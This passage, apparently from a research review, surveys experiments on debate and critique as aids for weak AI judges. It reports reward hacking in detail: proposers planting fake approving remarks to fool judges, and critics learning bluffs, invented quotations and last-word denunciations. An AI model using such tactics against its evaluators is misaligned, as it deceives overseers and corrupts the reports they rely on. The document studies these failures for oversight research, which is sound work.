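A competent opponent should be able to expose many of the tricks that fooled people in 2024 easily. The quotation check from the hidden-story debates would expose invented evidence, and an opponent can answer a selective quotation by quoting the sentence it leaves out. If a program passes the evaluator's tests but fails the official ones, a critic needs to find only one input on which it fails, which the evaluator can then check.

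Arcadia Alignment, a research group, has tested a version of this reply with recent models. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the proposer, wrote many solutions to each problem, and a weaker open model, the judge, scored them. On ten programming problems, selecting more strongly for the judge's approval made the chosen solutions more convincing but less often correct. When the judge also saw a critique of each solution, selection made the chosen solutions more accurate. Giving the proposer extra thinking tokens instead of giving the judge critiques did not prevent the decline. But on a set of abstract puzzles, selection raised accuracy by about 20 points even without critiques, so a proposer working without a critic does not always exploit a weak judge.

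The experiment has few problems, all with checkable answers, and it selects among outputs without training the model. But it comes closest here to comparing the same optimisation pressure with and without an opponent, and its results favour the optimists.

Their reply is less convincing when the evidence lies outside the answer. A critic that read only the Epoch write-ups could not have known about the reruns they left out. It would have needed the transcripts or experiment logs, and the skill to interpret them. A second opinion is also useful only if it is independent, as the invented GitHub user shows. And if developers train the critic to win approval too, that training rewards objections that sound better than they are.

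The studies of lone models are therefore poor evidence against debate and critique, but good reason not to assume that evaluators will keep up without help. Whether help is enough depends on four questions:

1. Does assistance work when the evaluator can already see all the evidence? Optimists expect critics to point out flaws that the evaluator missed. Pessimists suspect that most of the gains in debate came from revealing hidden text.
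2. Does it still work when developers train models to win the evaluator's approval? An opponent may punish misleading arguments, or both sides may learn to exploit the judge.
3. Does it keep working as the model pulls further ahead of its evaluator? The answer depends on whether critics improve faster than mistakes become harder to explain and check.
4. Do people judge more accurately with assistance, or do they simply defer to the model? Deference raises accuracy when the model is right and removes the check when it is wrong.

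## Does the help last when the evaluator can see all the evidence?

Debaters in the hidden-story experiments could settle a question by quoting a sentence the judge had not seen. When the judge already has all the evidence, debaters can only supply reasoning, such as where to look, which input to try, or why a step doesn't follow. A weak judge may assess that reasoning badly.

Judges are also harder to help when they can see all the evidence. Unlike a judge who is guessing, one who can read the material may already be right most of the time, so bad arguments can lower its accuracy by talking it out of correct verdicts. The most important comparison is therefore with the same judge working alone. Early signs were poor, since neither Parrish and colleagues nor Khan and colleagues had found that debate helped when the judge could see the full text.

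### Nine tasks, with and without a hidden text

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind made the first broad comparison in 2024. They used nine tasks with 128 questions each, and the judge always chose between the right answer and one wrong answer. In three tasks, only the debaters could read an article that contained the answer. In five others, the judge saw everything the debaters saw; these tasks covered college subjects, graduate-level science, common misconceptions, formal logic and grade-school maths. The ninth task used questions with images, which the judge could also see. Gemini 1.5 Pro did all the arguing in the main experiments. The judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro itself, all since replaced by much stronger models.

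When the judges couldn't see the article, debate made all of them except Gemma 7B more accurate. But all four were more accurate when they read the article themselves than when they relied on a debate between two stronger models. In these tasks, debate was therefore only a partial substitute for showing the judge the evidence.

On the five text tasks with nothing hidden, the effect of debate depended on the judge:

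| Judge | Accuracy after debate, compared with judging alone |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Lower |
| GPT-3.5 | Higher (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No significant difference (p = 0.10) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, the same model as the debaters | Lower |

Kenton and colleagues consider the middle two rows the most informative, because Gemma 7B was probably too weak to follow the arguments and Gemini 1.5 Pro had no stronger model to learn from. That leaves one small gain, and its p-value of 0.037 is not strong evidence given that four judges were tested. The image task showed no significant benefit either.

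Debate beat consultancy on all nine tasks, but the researchers acknowledge that consultancy is probably a weak baseline, because the consultant has to defend the wrong answer half the time. They also suspect that the judge models had little practice weighing debates, since developers tune models to answer questions directly. Some training in judging debates might help.

### Letting the model choose its side

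Kenton and colleagues also looked separately at cases where the model acting as consultant had to defend the answer it would have chosen anyway. Judges were about as easily convinced when the consultant was wrong as when it was right. In the earlier notation, $a - b$ was close to zero, so training on these verdicts would reward the model's mistakes about as much as its correct answers.

Adding an opponent to argue the other side made judges a little less accurate when the first model was right and much more accurate when it was wrong. On tasks where judges could see all the evidence, the two effects roughly cancelled out, leaving total accuracy about the same as in consultancy. Debate produced fewer false acceptances but more false rejections, which may be better for training if false acceptances do more harm. But some of the false rejections probably arose because the format forced the opponent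 to attack right answers as well as wrong ones.

### Persuasive debaters and unmoved judges

The most hopeful result of the hidden-story experiment was that judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive. Kenton and colleagues repeated that test with five debaters, from Gemma 7B to a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that submitted the best of four arguments. All five were more persuasive when defending the right answer, so the rating advantage $A$ was positive. When the judge couldn't see the article, $A$ seemed to grow slightly with a debater's overall rating, and judges became more accurate. When the judge could see everything, $A$ showed no clear trend and accuracy barely changed. Choosing the best of four arguments raised a debater's rating without significantly raising the judge's accuracy.

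Stronger debaters still led to slightly more accurate verdicts on average across all the tasks. Kenton and colleagues call this weakly promising and doubt that the stronger trend from the story debates extends much beyond that dataset. They attribute the difference to judges depending less on the debaters when they can see the question. This also limits how much a skilled liar can mislead the judge.

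The test is seriously limited as evidence about oversight, though, because none of the five debaters was stronger than the main judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro. A second run with Gemini 1.0 Pro as judge gave broadly similar results, but that model was only modestly weaker than Gemini 1.5 Pro.

In 2024, other researchers repeated the comparison on grade-school maths problems, using seven debaters and four judges. They paired right answers with 100 wrong ones that models had generated along with proofs. Debate was only slightly better than consultancy and did not consistently beat the unaided judge. Judges were not more accurate when debaters were more persuasive.

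The ratings in that experiment may help to explain why. Both Llama judges ranked GPT-4o as the least persuasive of the seven debaters, below even Llama 2 7B, while GPT-3.5 ranked itself first. If persuasiveness ratings mostly reflect what a judge finds familiar, there is no reason to expect a higher-rated debater to argue better for the truth. In the story debates, more persuasive debaters usually found better quotations. School maths problems contain no comparable evidence to find, and they may also have been too easy for the better judges to need help.

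### Two conditions for a useful critic

More recent models have produced much larger gains. Elasky and colleagues tested five pairings, each with a stronger model as both proposer and critic and a weaker model from the same family as judge. They used 976 programming-contest problems, graded by hidden tests, and the 120 evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. In these puzzles, the solver must work out a rule from a few example grids and produce a new grid exactly.

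The proposer wrote a solution, and the critic read it and decided whether to agree or disagree. Both then gave two rounds of speeches. The judge saw the problem, the solution and the speeches, and decided whether the solution was correct. In the consultancy used for comparison, the proposer defended its own solution without a critic, so neither format required a model to defend an answer it considered wrong. The researchers also had the judge assess the solution alone and with only the critic's opening statement.

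*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), an update from June, added three pairings on competition maths. The table gives macro-F1 multiplied by 100.

| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Solution alone | With proposer's defence | With one critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 66.1 | 69.2 | 84.6 | 83.3 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 72.9 | 74.1 | 75.2 | 73.9 |
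| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 78.9 | 77.7 | 77.3 | 79.1 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 71.9 | 76.6 | 89.6 | 90.6 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1 | 61.5 | 76.1 | 77.3 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 64.1 | 53.5 | 70.9 | 69.0 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 62.5 | 54.1 | 62.5 | 57.5 |
| Maths | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 75.0 | 68.2 | 72.7 | 74.6 |

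On three of the original five pairings, debate beat consultancy by 14 to 16 points. On the other two, the smaller Qwen and gpt-oss models on code, debate made no measurable difference, although the experiment could have missed a gain of up to about 3 to 5 points. Part of one large gain came from the prompt that made Qwen3.5-35B too suspicious of single speakers. With a simpler prompt, the gain on that pairing fell from 14.0 points to 7.3.

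Debate also beat the solution alone on those three pairings, by 15 to 19 points with the original prompts and by about 10 points on the Qwen pairing with the simpler prompt. The same comparison gave weak results in 2024, and these new results are the best evidence so far that help can last when nothing is hidden from the evaluator.

Compared with giving the judge the solution alone, debate helped only the larger Qwen pairing on maths. The gpt-oss pairing stayed level, and the smallest judge lost five points. Debate looks better against consultancy, which it beat significantly on two of the three pairings. But on all three, the proposer's defence had made the judge worse than it was with the solution alone, so debate was partly undoing that harm.

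A reader of the June post suspected that macro-F1 might favour debate because the score depends on the mix of right and wrong answers. Elasky and colleagues recalculated the results as balanced accuracy and found gains of 13 to 14 points on the three original pairings that had improved, so the choice of measure does not explain the gains.

Most of the improvement over consultancy came from the judge accepting fewer wrong solutions. Elasky and colleagues report that false acceptances fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, while false rejections changed little. These figures appear to be shares of all solutions, so they understate the change in how the judge treated wrong ones. On the larger Qwen code pairing, balanced accuracy, which averages the judge's accuracy on right and wrong solutions, rose by 14.3 points. If the judge accepted about as many right solutions as before, its rejection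 rate for wrong solutions must have risen by twice that, or about 29 points. About 26% of the solutions were wrong, so false acceptances would have fallen by about 7.5% of all solutions, which is within the reported range.

When Opus 4.5 saw only the solution, it was too inclined to reject it. A critique raised its acceptance rate by 33 points for right solutions and 8.5 points for wrong ones. A good critic can therefore correct a judge that rejects too much as well as one that accepts too much, at least when the critic can say that a solution is right.

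#### A critic that knows better than the judge

Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps when two conditions hold together, one of which is that the critic classifies solutions as right or wrong better than the judge does alone. In the two original pairings where debate produced no gain, the critic's macro-F1 was almost the same as the unaided judge's, so its arguments added nothing useful.

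People commonly assume that criticising an answer is easier than producing one, and this was true for all five pairings. Models that solved 60% to 74% of the problems classified 76% to 91% of the solutions correctly. Debate still failed on two of the pairings, because the judge could check solutions as well as the critic could.

A further test supports this account. The researchers kept the code transcripts from the larger Qwen pairing and replaced the 35B judge with the 122B model that had written them. The new judge scored 80.1 on the solution alone, up from 66.1, but 83.7 after a full debate, barely up from 83.3. Debate's advantage over consultancy shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3. So the critic helped the weaker judge mostly by providing a better model's opinion of the solution, although a critique from an equally capable model still helped a little.

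#### A judge that checks

The other condition is that the judge treats the critic's statement as a claim to check. Elasky and colleagues reviewed transcripts of correct verdicts and recorded how often the judge had verified the answer, for example by working through the problem itself. In the three successful pairings, judges verified the answer in 78% to 100% of the transcripts, whatever the format. The gpt-oss judge did so in 82% of transcripts in consultancy, 31% in debate, and 16% with a single critique and no further speeches. The smallest Qwen judge's rate also fell, from 67% in consultancy to 53% in debate and 25% with a single critique. Once a critic had spoken, these two judges tended to summarise its opinion.

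Telling a judge to check solutions is not enough if it checks them badly. The prompt that made Qwen3.5-35B too suspicious told it to verify every solution by working through an example. In the transcripts the researchers examined, the judge often invented counterexamples, some with arithmetic errors, and used them to overrule a proposer and a critic who were both right. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues similarly found that asking judges to reason step by step before giving a verdict made no difference to accuracy or lowered it, perhaps because weak judges replaced the debaters' reasoning with worse reasoning of their own.

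The two conditions failed on the same two pairings, so the data can't show which matters more. Both failures may be signs of a weaker model. Elasky and colleagues offer their rule as a hypothesis that fits five pairings. They suggest that developers measure the critic's lead over the judge on their own tasks before relying on debate.

### Why one critique did nearly all the work

On the successful pairings, the judge gave the same verdict after one critique as after a full debate in 94% to 99% of cases. The later speeches neither helped nor hurt. Reducing debates from three rounds to one also made no significant difference in Kenton and colleagues' experiments, and extra rounds added little in the story debates.

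This makes sense for code and grid puzzles, because a critic can often state the whole objection at once by naming an input that makes the program fail or an example grid that contradicts the proposed rule. The judge can then settle the matter by checking it. Further rounds should matter when a dispute is too large to check in one step, as in Irving and colleagues' prime-counting example, where each exchange halved the range in question. These experiments show that replies add little to short, checkable tasks, but none of them made debaters narrow down a dispute in that way, so they don't test the part of the theory that needs many rounds.

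The method also takes less compute without the replies. A developer who wants one rating per answer can generate the answer, ask an independent critic to assess it once, and give the answer and the assessment to the judge. Replies might still be useful in training, but Elasky and colleagues did not test this.

Two other results suggest that this simple method is reasonable. Giving the judge a second consultant, with its own solution and defence, did not close the gap to debate on code and made the smallest judge worse, so the benefit does not come from extra text or computation alone. Critics also erred mostly by endorsing bad solutions and seldom by inventing objections to good ones, so a judge who followed the critic rejected few correct solutions. CriticGPT, by contrast, often reported bugs that did not exist, but it had to list flaws, while these critics could agree with the solution.

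### When the critic is wrong

If judges really check the critic's claims, they should catch many of its mistakes. The June update gives the judge's recall, which is roughly how often it reached the right verdict, for the three pairings of open models:

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Recall when the critic was right | Recall when the critic was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 87.5% | 46.6% |
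| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 90.3% | 56.4% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 77.5% | 52.2% |

Elasky and colleagues comment that the judge was probably "just rubber stamping" much of the time, despite instructions to verify the solution independently. This fits poorly with the high verification rates, at least for Qwen3.5-35B, though a judge can work through a problem and still reach the conclusion the critic suggested.

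The description is a little harsh, since a judge that only copied the critic would score 100% when the critic was right and 0% when it was wrong. Critics also tend to be wrong on harder problems, where the judge would have struggled anyway. To measure how far a mistaken critic misleads the judge, the researchers would need to compare the judge's verdicts on those problems with and without the critique.

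But copying the critic might have worked just as well. Suppose the critic is right with probability $c$, and the judge's recall is $r$ when the critic is right and $w$ when it is wrong. The judge is more accurate than the critic only if the critic's mistakes that it corrects outnumber the correct opinions that it overrules:

$$w(1 - c) > (1 - r)\,c, \qquad \text{or} \qquad c < \frac{w}{1 - r + w}.$$

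With the figures from the larger Qwen pairing, $c$ has to be below about 79%. Above that, a developer would get more accurate ratings by using the critic's opinion alone. Elasky and colleagues found that, on the pairings where debate helped, the judge's macro-F1 ended within three points of the critic's, so the judge added little.

A developer would keep a weaker judge because it may not trust the critic. In that case the right-hand column matters most, because a critic trying to get a bad answer approved would make its errors as convincing as possible. The critics in this experiment were trying to classify solutions correctly, and the judge still corrected only about half of their mistakes. The judge and critic also came from the same model family, so they may miss the same errors. A judge from another family might catch more of the critic's errors, or might follow its reasoning less well.

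### A few checks can be worse than none

An evaluator may have access to all the evidence but only enough time to check a few points. *Limited verification can hurt debate oversight* (2026) describes an experiment on this intermediate case. Claude Opus 4.6 described three fictional worlds in about a page each and wrote 106 questions about them. One question was whether a blockade had strengthened or weakened a country's economy relative to its rival's. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B debated each question, one defending the right answer and the other the wrong one.

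The judge could not see the description, but it could ask another model, the "oracle", whether the text supported a particular statement. The experimenter varied how many such questions the judge could ask. The table shows how often the debater with the wrong answer won:

| Judge | No checks | 1 check | 2 checks | 5 checks | 20 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.9% | 8.8% | 9.4% | 5.3% | 0.0% |
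| Llama 3 8B | 18.6% | 21.4% | 26.1% | 23.0% | not tested |

Both judges made more mistakes with a few checks than with none. When the larger judge made a mistake, the oracle had usually misled it. For example, the judge asked whether the text stated that one party had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text said the party had paid and didn't mention a dispute, so the oracle should have replied that the text didn't address the point. Instead it answered "no", which made an honest debater look like a liar. The smaller judge's mistakes more often came from checking a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater and then trusting that debater's conclusion.

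The larger judge's result is limited evidence about the effect of checking. Without any checks, the judge was already right 98% of the time about worlds it had never read about, which suggests that the dishonest debaters were easy to spot. It had almost no mistakes left to correct, so an unreliable oracle could do little except add new ones. The smaller judge had more room to improve and still got worse, although only the increase in mistakes at two checks is hard to explain by chance. With 20 checks, the larger judge made no mistakes, but that test covered only 39 debates.

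The smaller judge's error is the more general risk. A check can show that a statement is true without showing that it is relevant, so a debater that expects spot checks can fill its case with accurate statements that don't support its answer. The opposing debater is supposed to point this out, but here the honest debater's objections often failed to keep the smaller judge from being misled.

### A helper instead of an opponent

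The strongest results in this section come from critics that were free to agree. A commenter on the June update objected that this is not adversarial debate and "just sounds like a scaffolded grader", meaning a grading procedure with an extra model added. Elasky and colleagues accept that their format is not adversarial, and say they chose it partly because it gives a fairer comparison with a consultant that also picks its own answer. Their experiment therefore measures how well a weak judge can use honest help. It can't show whether the judge would reach the right answer if one side were trying to mislead it.

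*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* comes closer to that test, using recent models. In this 2026 study, Carro and colleagues assigned two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 to opposite sides of claims about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. Neither side had a source text that the judge lacked. GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge rose from 84.9% before the debate to 90.4% after it. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though this decline could be due to chance (p = 0.068). The two judges were about equally accurate before the debate, so their starting accuracy doesn't explain why their results differed.

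The questions in that study were mainly about facts, which makes it hard to separate an information gap from a capability gap. A debater that learned more about an obscure technology in training has information the judge lacks, even though nobody has hidden a document. When debaters argue about a story, a program can check their quotes against the text, but here there is no text to check. If two debaters contradict each other about what happened, the judge has to rely on its own knowledge or on which account sounds more plausible. In programming or maths, the judge can at least work through a disputed step.

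Better debaters might still change these results. In an earlier study from February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako found that on ARC-AGI puzzles, choosing the best of four speeches helped debate more than it helped the other formats. They took this as a sign that reinforcement learning could make debate more useful, but called the idea speculative.

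## Does the help last when models are trained to win the evaluator's approval?

Elasky and colleagues used proposers and critics that hadn't been trained to win the judge's approval. Such training rewards whatever the judge approves of, over very many attempts. Wen and colleagues showed in 2024 that this can make a lone proposer's mistakes more convincing. A critic might prevent that by exposing the mistakes, or it might also learn to exploit the judge. Arnesen and colleagues found that training debaters to win made judges slightly more accurate, but their judge couldn't see the story being debated, so debaters could win by quoting it better.

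### Training against a weaker judge

In their 2026 study, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class to solve competition maths problems. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed unchanged and could solve about 67% of the held-out problems itself. The trained model started slightly below that level and soon passed it, so for most of the experiment a weaker model supervised a stronger one.

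The researchers compared three sources of reward. In the baseline, the judge read the proposer's solution and decided whether its final answer was correct. In debate, a critic first wrote a short attack on the solution, and the judge read both. In the third, a program compared the final answer with the known one, which gave a rough upper limit on what training with the judge's verdicts could achieve. In the other two, the researchers used the known answers only to measure the results.

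A single model played both proposer and critic, with different instructions, and reasoned privately before writing in either role. The judge voted eight times on each solution. The proposer's reward was its share of the votes, $r$, and the critic's was $1 - r$, so a six-to-two vote in the proposer's favor gave them 0.75 and 0.25. The critic's reward was therefore highest when the judge rejected the solution, whether or not the solution was right.

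Without a critic, the judge's approval kept rising, but the proposer's accuracy peaked early and then fell. The Matthews correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth declined steadily. With a critic, approval rose less, the correlation held up for much longer, and accuracy levelled off near its peak.

| Source of reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
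| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Known answers | 77.3% |

The critic recovered

$$\frac{74.7 - 72.6}{77.3 - 72.6} = \frac{2.1}{4.7} \approx 45\%$$

of the accuracy that the proposer lost by learning from a judge instead of from the known answers. This percentage is less certain than the two-point gain itself, because only one training run used the known answers. If the true peak of that run were 75.9%, the lower end of the reported range, the critic would have recovered about two thirds. The gain comes from four runs with a critic and three without. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate has the higher peak at 99.9%, but acknowledge that this is overconfident, since they counted several attempts at the same problem as independent.

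Comparing peaks also makes the baseline look better than it would be in practice. To stop training at the peak, a developer needs known answers to tell that accuracy has started to fall, and a developer who had those wouldn't need the judge. Without them, the developer would see only a rising approval rate, which looks like progress. The more useful result is that accuracy held up after the peak when there was a critic.

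That result is harder to interpret because the proposer also learned more slowly when trained with a critic. Only half of each batch trained it to solve problems, and the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep training stable. Slower learning by itself delays judge hacking, so it may explain part of the difference, but probably not all of it. When the researchers matched earlier and later versions of the players against each other, the critic seemed to stop improving about a quarter of the way through training and the proposer at about 40%. Accuracy then stayed level for the rest of the run, which would be surprising if the proposer were only taking longer to reach the same collapse.

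### What the proposer learned to write

The lone proposer learned to fill its solutions with approving comments written as if by the judge, or by a critic who was not there. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments, and by 60% nearly all did.

In one problem, a boss puts nine numbered letters on a secretary's pile during the day, and the secretary always types the top one. Letter 8 is done by lunch, and the question is how many typing orders are possible for the afternoon. The proposer assumed that letter 9 always comes first after lunch, so it counted only which of the first seven letters could remain and answered $2^7 = 128$. But letter 9 may already be typed by lunch, or may arrive later in the afternoon. If $k$ of the first seven letters remain, there are $k + 2$ possible orders, and the total is 704. The proposer's solution included the remarks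 "Bob can't find flaws" (Bob was the critic) and "Easy win". The judge repeated the argument step by step and approved it.

The proposer learned to write in a way that made the judge check less. During training, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial, even though the judge never changed.

Proposers trained with a critic did not pick up these habits, although they still skipped steps and occasionally declared a problem flawed. At its best, the critic helped the judge find errors, as debate's advocates hope. One solution calculated the minimum of an expression by assuming a quantity could reach its lower bound. The critic pointed out, in well under 100 words, that an equation that needs three positive solutions has only one at this bound. The judge worked through the algebra, agreed, and rejected the answer. In another case the critic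 invented an objection to a correct solution, and the judge checked the derivation and dismissed the objection.

Two other changes to the baseline made results worse. Letting the judge compare two solutions led to faster judge hacking, because the judge preferred solutions for reasons other than correctness. Making the proposer write in short numbered steps lowered its peak accuracy and made the later decline steeper, so tidier presentation did not provide the benefit that an adversary did.

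### A critic that also learns to exploit the judge

The results depended on limiting each critique to 50, 100 or 150 words. In preliminary runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks. The judge tended to believe them because of their length, so the critic won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues report in their post about the study that accuracy then collapsed. This makes sense, because if the judge rejects every solution, right and wrong ones get the same reward and the proposer has nothing to learn from.

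Even short critiques became less honest. The standard instructions were to confirm correct solutions, and early in training the critic often did. By the end it almost never did, because it got no reward for conceding. Instead it used bold type and capital letters, and insisted that the judge must reject a "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw". The critic also has the advantage of moving second, so it can fit its attack to a solution the proposer wrote without knowing what the attack would be.

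Kenton and colleagues think that debate training will probably lead to judge hacking by default unless developers restrict the players. But a critic limited to 150 words may be unable to explain a subtle error. Relying on a word limit also weakens the case that debate will keep working as models improve, because the limit addresses one weakness that the researchers happened to notice, and a stronger critic may find others.

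In the same study, a longer debate helped more than a shorter one when the judge was weak. The researchers weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words, so that it could hardly solve the problems itself. A lone proposer hacked this judge faster than it hacked the standard judge. A critique slowed the decline in accuracy, and adding the proposer's rebuttal slowed it further. With the rebuttal, the proposer trained by the weakened judge was nearly as accurate as one trained by the standard judge with a single critique.

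In preliminary runs, a rebuttal had made no difference with the standard judge, which agrees with the earlier finding that one critique provides nearly all the benefit. Replies may therefore matter mainly when the judge can't check the critic's claims. The critic made up quotations from the solution and bluffed about misread questions, and the proposer replied with accusations and capital letters. Even so, the judge paid more attention to the mathematics when it saw a rebuttal, perhaps because a reply to a bluff made it look at the solution again.

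### Better answers with worse verdicts

In July 2026, another team described a smaller experiment in which the proposer's answers improved while the judge's verdicts got worse. The proposer and critic were both Qwen3-30B-A3B, and the judge was the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B. The problems came from the harder half of a standard competition maths set. In the longer version of the debate, the proposer gave a solution, the critic attacked it, the proposer replied, and the critic responded once more.

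Accuracy rose during training. With the weak judge, it ended higher than in training without a critic but lower than in training on the known answers. After about 50 training steps, however, the judge began to reject more and more correct solutions, because the critic had learned to condemn every solution in strong, emotive language. In the longer debates, the critic learned to agree at first that the solution looked correct, which left the proposer nothing to rebut, and then to denounce it in the final speech, when nobody could reply. A judge as capable as the debaters also came to reject more correct solutions, but more slowly.

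The researchers blame the rules of the game, which rewarded the critic for every rejection, deserved or not, and let it speak last. They suggest penalising the critic when the proposer can show that an objection is spurious, or having both sides give their final statements at the same time.

Their published curves come from one run of each method, and they had put more work into the debate instructions than the baseline instructions. Kenton and colleagues add that the starting model could already solve and judge most of these problems, and think this is why the team limited the model's private reasoning to 768 tokens. A critic with little left to learn about mathematics can improve its results mainly by learning rhetoric. On harder problems, it can also improve by learning more mathematics, at least for a while.

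It may seem odd that a judge who is wrong more often can still teach a model to be right. Training does not need accurate verdicts, though. It needs right answers to win approval more often than wrong ones. Suppose, with invented figures, that a proposer is right 80% of the time and that two evaluators judge its answers:

| | Harsh evaluator | Lenient evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 20% | 95% |
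| Wrong answers accepted | 2% | 85% |
| Accuracy | 35.6% | 79% |
| Difference between the acceptance rates | 18 points | 10 points |

The harsh evaluator is wrong about nearly two thirds of the answers, but it is ten times as likely to approve a right answer as a wrong one. The lenient evaluator is almost equally likely to approve either. The harsh evaluator is therefore better for training, although its verdict on any particular answer is unreliable. Arcadia Alignment likewise notes that the judge in its own experiments only has to be informative on average.

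Verdicts can only deteriorate so far. If the critic also drove the acceptance of right answers down to 2%, the difference would be zero and learning would stop, as seems to have happened in the runs without a word limit.

In another test with the weakened judge, Kenton and colleagues told the proposer to give convincing wrong answers and the critic to steer the judge towards the wrong verdict. At first the proposer obeyed, sometimes clumsily, writing in one solution "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". Training soon overrode this instruction, and the proposer's accuracy peaked at about the same level as in ordinary debate. But the critic kept inventing errors, the judge kept believing it, and the verdicts were worse than in ordinary debate. The researchers call an instruction to mislead a mild test, because a model that had learned such a goal in training might not give it up so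 easily.

Whether bad verdicts matter depends on what the developer uses them for. Kenton and colleagues plan to deploy only the proposer's first answer and discard the critic and the judge. They compare the critic to a highly motivated defence attorney and accept that it may lie, as long as the proposer's answers are correct. That is reasonable for training a model, but it doesn't help someone who needs to know whether a particular answer is correct or whether the trained model is safe to release. Better answers also aren't evidence that stronger models make their evaluators more accurate, because the answers can improve while the evaluator gets worse.

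### Whether the critic needs an incentive to win

If pressure to win makes critics dishonest, a developer might prefer a critic without that pressure. Arcadia Alignment selected among written outputs instead of training a model, so it could test this by varying the pressure on each side separately. For each of 28 problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, all for about $500. The problems included programming tasks, grid puzzles and proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The main judge, Qwen3.6-35B, answered yes or no, and its probability of answering yes was the score.

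On the proofs, as on the programming problems, choosing the solution that the judge scored highest lowered the share of correct solutions, and an ordinary critique reversed this drop. The researchers then gave the critic an incentive to lower the judge's score by choosing, out of ten critiques, the one that lowered it most. This did not measurably change the accuracy of the chosen solutions on any of the three kinds of task. A small effect could have gone undetected, because the estimates become noisier as selection concentrates on a few extreme critiques.

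In a follow-up comment, one of the researchers reports that averaging the judge's score over several ordinary critiques helped a lot. Using the same number of critiques to find the most damaging one helped only a little more, except on programming problems with rebuttals. This suggests that the critic helps less by acting as an adversary than by getting the judge to examine a solution several times, prompted differently each time by a stronger model.

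Selection for damaging critiques helped on five of the ten programming problems, where it favoured critics that found an input on which the program failed. One program was meant to compute the average number of random steps needed to visit every point in a network of $N$ arms of length $M$, starting from the centre. In a typical critique, the critic tried a few small cases and concluded that the program got them all right "accidentally", and the judge then gave the program a 59% chance of being correct. In the most damaging critique, the critic stated that for two arms of length one the program gives 6 and the correct answer is 4, and the judge's estimate fell to zero.

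The program is wrong on that input, but the correct answer is 5. The first step reaches one end, and each two-step trip after that has an even chance of reaching the other, so the average is $1 + 2 \times 2 = 5$ steps. The critic had found a real failure but supported it with a miscalculation, and the judge reached the right verdict without noticing the error. On another problem, where even the best critics could not find a failing input, selecting for damage made the results worse.

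Adding a rebuttal helped on programs and puzzles but lowered accuracy on the Lean proofs. On those proofs, giving the proposer more thinking tokens also worked better than debate. One reason may be that the debaters had no private scratchpad. A critic often claimed several flaws and retracted them before finding a real one, and by then the judge had reason to distrust the critic.

Kenton and colleagues, by contrast, consider it essential to train the critic and the proposer together. In their preliminary runs, critics that stayed fixed while the proposer trained did no better than having no critic, or did worse. The difference between selection and training may explain the disagreement. Selection picks the most convincing of at most 20 solutions to one problem, drawn from the 50, and carries nothing over to the next problem. In training, the proposer can learn a trick that works on every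 problem, and if the critic never changes, the proposer can learn to exploit it along with the rest of the fixed evaluator.

Another of their experiments supports this explanation. Cutting the training problems to a fifth made a model trained on the known answers much worse at new problems, but it hurt a model trained on the judge's approval less. Skill at pleasing the judge seems to carry over to new problems more easily than skill at mathematics, probably because the judge has the same weaknesses whatever the question. However, the runs with fixed critics were preliminary. A fair comparison would train one proposer against a fixed critic and another against a learning critic, with the same starting model and the same problems.

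### An opponent without arguments

An August 2026 experiment tested what an opponent adds when each side can only choose evidence and cannot use language. It was based on the demonstration in Irving and colleagues' 2018 proposal, in which the judge saw a few pixels of an image. The researchers divided each image into 36 squares, and the judge, a small network, classified the image from four of them. In consultancy, one agent named a class and showed the four squares that made that class most convincing to the judge. In debate, an opponent chose two of the four squares to undermine the claim. The agents needed no training because a computer searched all their options.

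The researchers weakened the agents by making them choose at random among their better options. At the weakest setting, the squares were random, and the agent named the class that the judge favoured on average across all 58,905 possible sets of four squares. The table compares this setting with agents at full strength. In the altered versions, the researchers removed the simple statistical differences between the classes, which makes the judge easier to mislead.

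| Images | Agent right, random evidence | Agent right, consultancy | Agent right, debate | Judge right, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 93.5% | 90.4% | 95.3% | 89.9% |
| Digits, altered | 94.7% | 72.0% | 93.3% | 75.8% |
| Clothing | 79.4% | 72.6% | 79.6% | 77.4% |
| Clothing, altered | 72.5% | 50.6% | 73.6% | 64.3% |
| Photographs | 49.1% | 40.9% | 47.8% | 42.9% |
| Photographs, altered | 44.4% | 31.5% | 40.3% | 33.3% |

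As consultants grew stronger, the classes they named were correct less often, by 3 to 23 percentage points, because they found rare sets of squares that fooled the judge. In debate, accuracy hardly changed with the agents' strength, because an opponent who controls half of the squares can break up any such set. But even at the most favourable strength, debate beat random evidence by less than three points. The opponent mainly prevented the loss of accuracy that stronger agents would otherwise have caused.

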